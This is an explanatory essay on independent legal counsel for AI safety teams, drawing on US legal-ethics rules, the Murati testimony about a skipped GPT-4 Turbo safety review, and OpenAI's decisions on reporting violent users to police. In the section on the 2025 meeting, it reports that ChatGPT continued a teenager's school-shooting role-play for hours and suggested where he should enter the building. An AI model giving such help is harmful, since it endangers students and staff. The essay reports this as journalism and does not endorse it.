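# Whether AI safety teams need legal advice independent of the company's legal department

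## Whom a company's lawyers represent

A safety team at an AI company is the staff who assess, test or limit the risks of the company's systems, including those who investigate misuse. They may want to hold back a model, report an incident, publish a finding or show test results to an outside evaluator, and any of these steps can involve a regulation, a contract or a confidentiality agreement. For legal advice, they usually ask in-house counsel, who are lawyers employed by the company and working under a general counsel. The general counsel typically reports to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the products that the safety team may want to delay. This reporting line raises the question of whether a safety team can rely on the company's legal department or needs advice from somewhere else.

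An AI safety team can also get legal advice from lawyers outside the company's legal department. Outside counsel are lawyers at a separate firm, and their independence depends on who hires, instructs and pays them. Separate counsel are lawyers who advise a team, a committee or a person and take no instructions from the general counsel. Personal counsel are lawyers whose client is the individual employee. Few writers have directly addressed which of these AI safety teams should use, so the analysis has to start from the general rules for company lawyers in the United States.

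### The client is the organisation

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of US lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and the states adopt their own versions. Rule 1.13, which Matthews and Rossi reprint in full in *Materials for PLR Presentation*, covers lawyers who work for organisations. Under paragraph (a), the lawyer represents the organisation itself, "acting through its duly authorized constituents". Constituents are the organisation's directors, officers, employees, members and shareholders. Holding one of these positions does not by itself make someone the lawyer's client. This applies to both the chief executive and a junior researcher, although the chief executive can usually speak for the client and the researcher usually cannot.

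An employee therefore does not become a client by talking to company counsel. When a lawyer interviews employees for an internal investigation, according to the Oregon State Bar, what they say is the organisation's confidential information, and the lawyer may not share information about the work with them unless the organisation has authorised it or another rule allows it. A safety researcher could give company counsel a full account of a failed test and have no right to hear what counsel concluded from it.

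Paragraph (f) of Rule 1.13 covers the moment when interests diverge. If the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the organisation's interests are adverse to those of the person across the table, the lawyer must explain who the client is. Paragraph (g) allows the lawyer to represent an employee as well as the organisation, subject to the ordinary rule on conflicts. Where the organisation has to consent to the double role, the consent must come from an appropriate official other than the employee concerned, or from the shareholders. (Another paragraph obliges a lawyer who knows of certain serious violations to refer them up the organisation, a duty owed to the organisation and not to the employee who raised the alarm.)

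Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that something else, such as duties to another client or a third person or the lawyer's own interests, will materially limit the representation. The lawyer may still go ahead if they reasonably believe they can represent each client competently and diligently, each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing, the law doesn't prohibit the arrangement, and the clients aren't bringing claims against each other in the same proceeding. California, where OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters, has its own version of the rule. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, lawyers there must also disclose certain relationships with witnesses or parties in a matter, even when those relationships pose no significant risk to the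 representation.

A lawyer who advises two teams that disagree may have no conflict of interest under Rule 1.7, even if people would ordinarily call it one. Suppose a safety team wants to delay a launch and a product team wants to go ahead. Neither team is the lawyer's client. Both are groups of constituents within the company, and the lawyer's task is to advise the company. Their dispute creates a conflict under the rule only if something more is present, for instance if the lawyer also represents one of the executives personally, or if the lawyer approved the launch and would be embarrassed by a finding that it broke company policy. This is an inference from the text of the rule, but it follows closely from who the client is. A safety team that distrusts the legal department's advice will therefore often have no ethics rule to invoke.

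Under Rule 2.1, the company can expect independent professional judgment and candid advice from its lawyer. The lawyer may also raise relevant moral, economic, social and political considerations. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) notes that the ABA text has stayed essentially the same since 1983. The University of Houston Law Center's *Counselor* quotes the official comment to the rule, under which a client is entitled to the lawyer's honest assessment even when the facts are unpleasant. So an in-house lawyer who thinks a launch is reckless may tell the company so, and cannot shade the legal analysis to suit the chief executive.

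But the lawyer owes this duty to the client, so it requires honesty with the company and does not entitle the safety team to the same advice. A lawyer can also exercise independent judgment while still depending on the general counsel for assignments, pay and promotion. Rule 2.1 forbids the lawyer to give way to that dependence but does nothing else about it.

### Who controls the privilege

Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep confidential communications out of legal proceedings if they were made to obtain legal advice. When the client is one person, that person holds the right. The leading federal decision on how the privilege applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

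In January 1976 independent accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, consulted outside counsel and the chairman of the board, and the company opened an internal investigation. The lawyers sent foreign managers a questionnaire signed by the chairman, then interviewed the recipients and about 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and sent a copy of its report to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. The tax authority demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes, but Upjohn refused to hand them over.

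The appeal court had held that privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice. It feared that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a broad zone of silence over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It reasoned that lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, often hold the facts its lawyers need, and are frequently the people who must carry out the advice. It concluded that limiting privilege to the control group would discourage conversations that help a company obey the law.

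This can help safety staff. A researcher can describe a problem to company counsel, and the company can withhold that conversation from an opponent in later litigation, which makes it easier for the company to encourage frank reports. But the privilege protects the communication, not the underlying facts. The government could still question Upjohn's employees about what they knew, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. If a model gave dangerous instructions in a test, an investigator can still ask the tester what the model did, even if the tester has already told counsel. It is harder to determine when privilege covers safety research itself, a question that arose in a dispute over Meta's work on child safety.

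The Court also declined to set a general rule. It relied on the facts that the employees spoke to counsel at their superiors' direction, about matters within their duties, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and that the company kept their answers confidential. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but wanted a clearer standard so that companies could predict what courts would protect. His complaint has some merit for safety teams. A researcher who writes to a lawyer unprompted and copies six colleagues is in a different situation from the employees in *Upjohn*. A court might well protect the message anyway, but the decision does not guarantee it. State law can differ too. A California appeal court declined to follow *Upjohn* in 2003 on state-law grounds, according to a note in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion.

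*Upjohn* did not settle who may waive the privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), which involved a failed commodity brokerage. The brokerage's former lawyer cited the firm's privilege in refusing to answer 23 of the regulator's questions. The firm's bankruptcy trustee then waived the privilege over the objection of people who had run the firm, and the Court upheld the waiver. The Court also described the rule for solvent companies, on which both sides agreed. Management controls the privilege, normally through officers and directors, who must act in the company's interest and not their own. When management changes, control passes to the new managers, who can disclose what their predecessors told the company's lawyers even if the predecessors object.

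The company controls whether what an employee tells its lawyers stays confidential. If a safety researcher tells company counsel in confidence that she signed off a test she had doubts about, future management can give that statement to a regulator without her consent. She also cannot release counsel's advice on her own authority, even if she thinks the public ought to see it.

### The Upjohn warning

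Because employees easily misread this situation, company lawyers give what the profession calls an Upjohn warning before an internal interview. The Supreme Court did not itself deal with such warnings. The practice grew up afterwards, and the ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), the work of a task force of the ABA's White Collar Crime Committee, proposed standard wording. In substance, the lawyer tells the employee the following:

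- The lawyer represents only the company and does not represent the employee.
- The purpose of the interview is to gather facts so that the lawyer can advise the company.
- Privilege protects the conversation, but it belongs solely to the company.
- The company alone may waive it and disclose the conversation to others, including federal or state agencies, without notifying the employee.
- The employee must keep the conversation confidential, except from his or her own lawyer, but may discuss the facts of what happened.

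The lawyer then asks whether the employee has questions and is willing to proceed. The Working Group recommended giving the warning orally from a prepared text and keeping a record of it.

The warning gives the employee fair notice, and it also helps the company use what he says. The Working Group explained that federal prosecution guidelines had given companies under investigation a reason to waive privilege and hand over employees' statements in return for cooperation credit. An employee who reasonably believed the company's lawyer also represented him might claim the privilege for himself and block the disclosure. A clear warning makes that claim much harder.

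Several of the Working Group's suggested answers show how little help company counsel can give at that point. If an employee asks "Do I need a lawyer?", counsel should say that they cannot advise on that, but that the employee has the right to one. Counsel may also mention any company policy of paying for the employee's lawyer. If the employee asks what happens if he refuses to cooperate, counsel should tell him the company's policy, which in most companies allows discipline up to dismissal.

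The confidentiality part of the warning can go too far. Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government* describes a 2015 settlement between the SEC and KBR, an engineering and construction company. In a confidentiality document, KBR warned employees in internal interviews that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview or its subject matter with outsiders without first getting clearance. The SEC was concerned that such language could stifle whistleblowing. KBR paid $130,000, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to change its practices. For safety staff, a restriction on discussing the subject matter is much broader than one on discussing the interview, since the subject matter may be the model they test every day. The sample script in Matthews and Rossi asks the employee not to discuss the conversation without authority from the company or its counsel, but it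 lacks the Working Group's express reminder that the employee may discuss the facts. A cautious researcher who heard only the shorter script could easily conclude that she may not speak to a regulator at all.

All this concerns interviews that the company arranges. Safety staff more often start the conversation themselves, and the guidance for those conversations is looser. The ABA WCCC Working Group called the need for a warning less apparent when an employee approaches counsel. It said the need depends on whether the employee is reporting their own conduct or someone else's, whether the report exposes the company to liability, and whether it questions the integrity of management. The Working Group advised a warning whenever a conflict is likely. It also considered giving every employee a written warning on joining the company. That would set expectations early, but might make employees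 less candid with lawyers about everything.

### Three kinds of question

Safety staff bring company counsel questions that look alike and call for different advisers.

Some questions are about what the law requires of the company. For example, a team may find during testing that a model can give detailed help with a cyberattack, and want to know whether the company must tell a government body and by when. The company's lawyer can answer this without a conflict, because any duty to report, and any penalty for failing to, would fall on the company. Answering such questions is part of in-house counsel's job, and Rule 2.1 requires them to answer candidly. If the law is vague, the team may still have reason to get a second opinion, because a company under commercial pressure has an interest in the narrower reading, and that could affect the quality of its lawyer's advice.

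Other questions are about what authority the team has under company policy. A written policy might say that no new model can be released until the safety team has finished its tests. If the product team retrains an existing model and calls the result an update, it may be unclear whether the head of safety testing can stop the release. Formally, the company's lawyer can answer this too, because the policy belongs to the company and both teams are constituents of the same client. But the lawyer takes the client's instructions from its "duly authorized constituents", and the dispute is about who has that authority. The general counsel, who interprets the policy, may also report to an executive who wants the release. Rule 1.7 treats this as a conflict only if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's own interests, or duties to someone else, will materially limit the advice. Otherwise the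 lawyer may advise, and the safety team has to decide how far to trust the answer. The argument for separate counsel is strongest for questions like this, because the rules of professional conduct do little to address the problem.

The remaining questions are about what the individual risks. A researcher may want to give an outside evaluator or a regulator test results that her managers would rather keep internal. She needs to know whether the company could dismiss her, sue her under her confidentiality agreement or cancel her shares. Company counsel should not answer these questions. Under the ABA's Rule 4.3, also reprinted by Matthews and Rossi, a lawyer may not give a person without a lawyer any legal advice except to get one, if that person's interests conflict with the client's or have a reasonable possibility of doing so. Here the client is the researcher's employer, which is also the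 party most likely to act against her, so there is plainly a reasonable possibility of conflict.

A researcher who is wondering whether to go outside the company needs a lawyer who will not report the conversation to it. Joint representation under Rule 1.13(g) would not give her that. Under Matthews and Rossi's sample letter for such arrangements, the lawyer must be free to share with each client anything the other discloses, and may have to withdraw from representing one or both if their interests later diverge. She therefore needs personal counsel. A lawyer for the safety team as a whole might not be enough, because if that lawyer's client is the company, acting through the team, the lawyer may still report the conversation to the company.

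In practice the three kinds come up together. A researcher who asks the legal department whether an incident is reportable may go on to mention that she had the power to halt the test and did not use it. She has moved from the company's duties to her own possible liability without noticing, and the lawyer may not notice either until she has said it.

### The case for in-house advice

In-house counsel can still be a good source of advice on routine work. Molly Kovite, general counsel at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, described the advantages in a 2026 post for AI safety organisations considering hiring a lawyer. An in-house lawyer sees the work as it happens and can spot legal problems that nobody thought to ask about, while outside counsel know only what the client tells them. In-house lawyers also learn the organisation's priorities and tolerance for risk, can push back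 when outside counsel are too conservative, and can explain the answer in terms the staff understand. Kovite presents this as one lawyer's experience and writes about advice to whole organisations, but the points also apply readily to a safety team, whose questions are often technical and hard to explain to an outsider.

A team that has only hours to decide whether to shut off a model does not have time to brief a new firm. Legal advice also has to reach someone who can act on it. In *Upjohn*, the general counsel had held his post for 20 years and could take the matter straight to the chairman, and the questionnaire went out under the chairman's signature. A lawyer retained by one department seems unlikely to get that result. A single legal department also helps a company take one position on what a statute means. With two sets of lawyers, staff might follow different rules and a regulator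 might hear different accounts.

Kovite counts it as a strength that in-house counsel calibrate their advice to the organisation's tolerance for risk. This creates a difficulty for AI safety teams that she does not spell out. The company's tolerance for risk may be exactly what the team disputes, and the lawyer will have learned it largely from management. She also recommends lawyers whom colleagues enjoy gossiping with, because such lawyers hear more and can better protect the organisation. That is sound advice for an employer, but it gives employees reason to remember that the lawyer they are gossiping with represents the company.

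It is unclear whether any AI developer already gives its safety team separate counsel. The professional rules and guidance discussed above were not written with AI developers in mind, and Kovite's post does not mention such an arrangement. This is weak evidence either way, because a company could let its safety team call an outside firm directly, or assign the team a lawyer who answers to the board, without announcing it.

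## OpenAI in 2023: what had the lawyers said about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo?

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, later said under oath that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her that year that the legal department had decided a new model could skip an internal safety review. She said she then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and he gave her a different answer. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was responsible for the review.

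Murati received the advice of the company's lawyers through an executive responsible for releasing products, and she came to believe that he had misreported it. She was not complaining that the lawyers were biased. A company might be able to fix the way legal advice is passed on for much less than the cost of separate counsel.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, described it as an internal board responsible for reviewing new models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article summarising reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a joint safety committee between OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor. The article does not call this committee the DSB, but it was very probably the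 same body.

That summary also describes two earlier episodes involving the joint committee. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These are journalistic findings, not testimony. Hagey's account, which the newspaper excerpted from her book on Altman, draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

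In the first episode, the directors heard about the committee's decisions from Altman rather than from the committee, much as Murati later heard about the lawyers' advice from him. The India test suggests that Microsoft sometimes went ahead without the committee, despite having a part in it. It is unclear how many members Microsoft supplied or whether either company had a veto. No charter or contract for the DSB appears to be public, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI had to use the DSB.

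### What the witnesses said

The sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Elon Musk filed the suit in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 6 May the court played a recording of Murati's deposition (questioning under oath before trial).

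TechYes (2026), which reproduces a report by The Verge, gives the fullest version. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." After speaking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Harrison Dupré's article also relies on The Verge, so it adds little independent support.

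The Verge's report refers to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from the deposition of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on 1 October 2025. Before the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about it, she called it "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

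Sutskever did not know what the lawyers had said. He testified that every screenshot in that section of his memo came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. His memo therefore doesn't independently corroborate Murati's account. The screenshots might corroborate it if they show messages that Altman or Kwon wrote at the time, but the transcript of Sutskever's deposition does not reproduce them.

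That leaves Murati as the only first-hand witness. She testified under penalty of perjury, and she had both criticized and supported Altman. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026), she complains that he told different people opposite things, but also says she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal. However, she now runs her own AI company, and she was asked about her understanding of events.

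Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to this allegation. Altman testified that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, according to Axios. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both arguments concern Musk's motives and do not address Murati's account. The closest thing to a reply is Eddy's questioning of Sutskever, which showed how little Sutskever had checked. That was a fair point against the memo, but it does not address the account of Murati, who did ask Kwon.

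The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not show whether Altman misreported his lawyers' advice.

### What Kwon might have said

None of these accounts gives Kwon's own words. Several different answers from him would be consistent with Murati's testimony:

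- Kwon had said that the model needed review, and Altman reported the opposite.
- Kwon had given no view, and Altman claimed legal backing that he did not have.
- Kwon had given a qualified answer, for example that the model could skip review if it differed only slightly from GPT-4, and Altman left out the condition.
- Kwon had said that no law or contract required review, and Altman treated this as an answer about company policy as well.

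Murati's flat "No" fits the first two better. The last two could have come about through haste or misunderstanding. At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy asked him whether he knew if Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman about the matter. Sutskever replied that he had heard this from Murati and believed it. If Murati was right, Kwon and Altman had at least discussed the review, which makes it less likely that Kwon had expressed no view. But this is weak evidence, because it is Sutskever's recollection of what Murati told him about Kwon.

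Eddy also asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember. Kwon later became OpenAI's chief strategy officer. If he had already left the legal department when Murati went to him, she was checking one executive's account of the legal advice against another's. Kwon might still have known what the lawyers thought, but anyone who wants to verify legal advice needs to know which lawyer gave it, not just that it came from "the legal department."

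### Law, contract and company policy

Whether GPT-4 Turbo "needed" to go through the DSB could be a question about OpenAI's legal obligations or about its own rules.

No general US statute in 2023 required a developer to put a new language model through an internal safety board. A legal duty is more likely to have come from a contract, because OpenAI apparently shared the board with Microsoft. If OpenAI had promised Microsoft that certain models would go through the DSB, skipping it could have been a breach, and OpenAI's lawyers were the right people to ask about that. The India test does not show whether such a promise existed, because Microsoft may have broken a binding rule or may not have been bound by one.

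The policy question was whether OpenAI's own procedures covered a model like GPT-4 Turbo. It resembles the earlier example of a product team that calls a retrained model an update. Someone who wanted a quick release could argue that the company had already reviewed GPT-4, and a more cautious colleague could answer that a modified model may behave differently and needs fresh tests. A lawyer can interpret the written procedure, but engineers need test results to judge whether the technical changes were large enough to create new risks. If the procedure allowed exceptions, someone with the authority to grant one also had to do so, and a lawyer's finding that the law requires no review does not count as an exception to company policy.

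The statement that Murati attributed to Altman does not distinguish between the contract and the policy. A chief executive who says that the lawyers see no need for a review may be right about the contract and still mislead his staff about the policy. He also makes the decision harder to challenge, because engineers are reluctant to argue with lawyers about what is legally necessary. Attributing the decision to the legal department made it look as though there was nothing to dispute, whereas if Altman had told Murati that skipping the review was his own decision, she could have disputed his judgment or taken the matter to the directors.

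OpenAI later published more about who decides. In December 2023, as the journalist Anna Tong reported, it announced a framework under which an advisory group would review safety reports and send them to executives and the board. The executives would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them. In May 2024, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on models' capabilities and made recommendations before deployment, a statement the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited in a letter to Altman. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can now also halt a release. A published procedure makes it easier to notice when the company skips a step. It does less to prevent arguments about whether a modified model has to go through the procedure at all, which seems to have been the issue with GPT-4 Turbo.

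### Whether separate counsel would have helped

Murati discovered the discrepancy by asking Kwon, who already worked for the company. Kwon did not confirm Altman's account, although a general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. If Kwon was still speaking for the legal department, this is weak evidence that its advice was sound, or at least that he had not adjusted it to suit Altman. A separate lawyer acting for Murati would also have had to ask Kwon first, because an outsider could not have known what OpenAI's lawyers had told Altman.

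As chief technology officer, Murati could question a senior colleague about something the chief executive had told her. Most safety staff could not have done this so easily. A junior researcher who hears from a manager that "legal has signed off" may not know which lawyer to call, and may worry that calling will look like an accusation. A company could address this by giving safety staff of any rank a standing right to question the lawyer responsible for their area without going through a manager. This suggestion is an inference from the experience of one executive, who was not a member of a safety team in the usual sense.

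Written advice would probably have helped more. The lawyer could send one short email to both the executive and the safety reviewers. It would identify the model and how it differs from the last version reviewed, name the contract or policy considered, and give the conclusion with any conditions. The company could then adopt a rule that the review goes ahead unless the reviewers have such an email. If Kwon had given no view, there would have been no email and the review would have continued. If he had attached a condition, or addressed only the contract with Microsoft, Murati could have read that for herself. Altman might still have been able to cancel the review, but he would have had to present that as his own decision.

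Written advice has drawbacks. It leaves a record that an opponent may later demand in litigation. If an email is mainly about how to apply an internal safety procedure, a court might treat it as business advice, which privilege does not cover. Lawyers who worry about this may prefer to advise orally, or may write so cautiously that the answer is of little use. One way around the problem is for the lawyer to write only about the law and the contract, and for the executive who decides the policy question to sign a separate note. That would also stop a legal opinion from passing as a policy decision.

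Separate counsel would have been more useful if Kwon had told Murati that no review was necessary and she thought he had read the contract or the policy too narrowly. It would also have been more useful if he had first advised a review and then changed his mind under pressure from the chief executive. In either case, direct access would only have given Murati the disputed advice sooner, and she would have needed another lawyer to assess it. The reported testimony describes neither situation, so the dispute supports direct access and written advice much more strongly than a separate lawyer.

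OpenAI's directors also had to rely on second-hand information. Toner later said that Altman had for years withheld information from them and misrepresented what was happening at the company (Fortune, 2024). Yet the section of Sutskever's memo on GPT-4 Turbo gave the directors Kwon's opinion as Murati had described it to Sutskever, who had not checked it with Kwon. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. It is unclear whether any director asked Kwon what he had advised, although a short written answer from him could have told them whether the accusation was true.

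## OpenAI's lawyers and investigators on reporting users to the police

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff met to decide when the company should tell the police about a user who might hurt someone. Investigators reportedly wanted to report many more users, while the legal team argued for giving users more privacy. The investigators were in the same meeting as the lawyers, unlike Murati, who had heard the lawyers' view second-hand in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. But they still needed to know whether the lawyers were explaining what the law allowed or saying what they thought the company should do.

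### The 2025 meeting

Citing unnamed sources, Georgia Wells of the Wall Street Journal reported in *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* that staff had objected inside the company when it did not alert the police to users who described plans for violence. According to the Indian news outlet Mint's summary of the Journal's account, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to go through about ten cases and work out criteria for referrals. OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators pushed for far more. The legal team argued for privacy, which echoed views that Altman had expressed internally.

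One case concerned a teenager at a Tennessee high school whose conversations with ChatGPT looked like preparation for a school shooting. OpenAI contacted the police about the student. Its leaders decided not to report a teenager in Texas who used the chatbot to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and suggested where he should enter the building. OpenAI employees know of no violence by him since.

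The Texas case partly supports both sides. The leaders could not have known that the teenager would do nothing, and many people would want the police to check on an armed boy with a map of his school. But he apparently did nothing, and a police visit might have harmed him.

The published account does not quote the lawyers, so it is unclear whether they were expressing a view about policy, such as "users should have more privacy," or giving legal advice, such as "we can't legally share this conversation." A colleague who disagreed might have described both statements to a reporter in the same way.

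### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning" (NPR, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The plaintiffs say the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling Canada's national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

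It is unclear how many employees wanted a report. About a dozen discussed making one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises an earlier Wall Street Journal story, but that does not mean all of them supported it. The mother of one victim later said that 12 employees had advocated contacting the authorities, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). In Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the police.

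OpenAI's management decided not to report Van Rootselaar to the police. A spokesperson later said the activity did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." The company closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting, although it had a system for catching repeat offenders, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

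On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. After the attack, OpenAI told the RCMP about her use of ChatGPT.

The first lawsuit came in March, when the parents of a badly wounded girl accused OpenAI of knowing that the shooter was planning an attack. By then the company had said that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April Altman apologised to the town in a letter, and seven families sued in California. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, claiming that one phone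 call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

After the Canadian government demanded safety changes, OpenAI committed to notifying authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The company also says it would refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police if it appeared today. It is unclear whether OpenAI rewrote its threshold for reporting users or started applying the old one less strictly.

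### What the court filings show about the lawyers

The reported filings do not show what OpenAI's lawyers advised about Van Rootselaar. The meeting about criteria and the decision on her account happened in the same summer, but Mint does not say which came first or whether her case was among the ten. The lawyers' general argument for privacy does not establish that they stopped a report about her.

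The September complaints instead allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. He also denied that politics or public relations played any role. In the reported statement, he did not say who made the decision. British Columbia alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why are OpenAI and Sam Altman being sued over a school shooting?*, its complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the media. To that extent, the complaint does not independently confirm the press reports.

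In November 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is an online service and so falls outside product liability law. These arguments are poor evidence of what the legal department said in 2025, because a company defending a lawsuit can argue that it had no duty to report someone even if its own lawyers had urged it to do so.

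On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints by 8 December. Those complaints should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were. They probably won't contain legal advice, since OpenAI controls the privilege over it and had no obvious reason to share it with the plaintiffs. The advice could come out later if OpenAI argues in its defence that it relied on counsel, because a company generally can't use legal advice as a defence and also keep it secret. The plaintiffs might also argue that what the lawyers said was never privileged because it was mainly business advice.

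### What the law permitted

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prohibits companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications (18 U.S.C. § 2702). Under an exception, a provider may disclose contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the provider to do so.

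If nobody at the company believes there is an emergency, the statute's exception does not apply, and a lawyer who advises against disclosure is giving legal advice. OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk" resembles the statutory test, so the lawyers may have helped write it with the statute in mind. Van Rootselaar sent the messages in June 2025, eight months before the attack, so a careful lawyer could have doubted that they called for disclosure without delay. But the exception depends on what the provider believes in good faith. If the company's own investigators thought that a user was about to hurt people, their opinion would have been good evidence of that belief.

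The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover a disclosure to the RCMP. OpenAI could perhaps have told the FBI and left it to warn the Canadians. It is also unclear whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and OpenAI could argue that it is the recipient of whatever people type into ChatGPT. In December, Corley rejected OpenAI's reliance on the Act, but she was deciding whether to seal court records, so her order does not settle when a company may call the police.

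OpenAI was already making 15 to 30 referrals to the police a year, which suggests that its lawyers did not think the law prohibited them in general.

The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI had a duty to act, and one of them has invoked the duty that California places on psychotherapists under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon released him, and nobody warned Tarasoff before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the intended victim or calling the police. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient,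 since people ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence.

Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI told the court it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, pointing out that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed one. This position has some force, since a therapist examines a patient over time, while OpenAI's reviewers read a transcript from someone they have never met. A California statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI knew much more than a stranger would, because its staff had read the conversations. According to Corley's order, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said that she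 was a minor and described mental health problems.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No court appears to have extended *Tarasoff* to an AI company. Corley may not decide that question, because OpenAI has asked her to send the cases to British Columbia.

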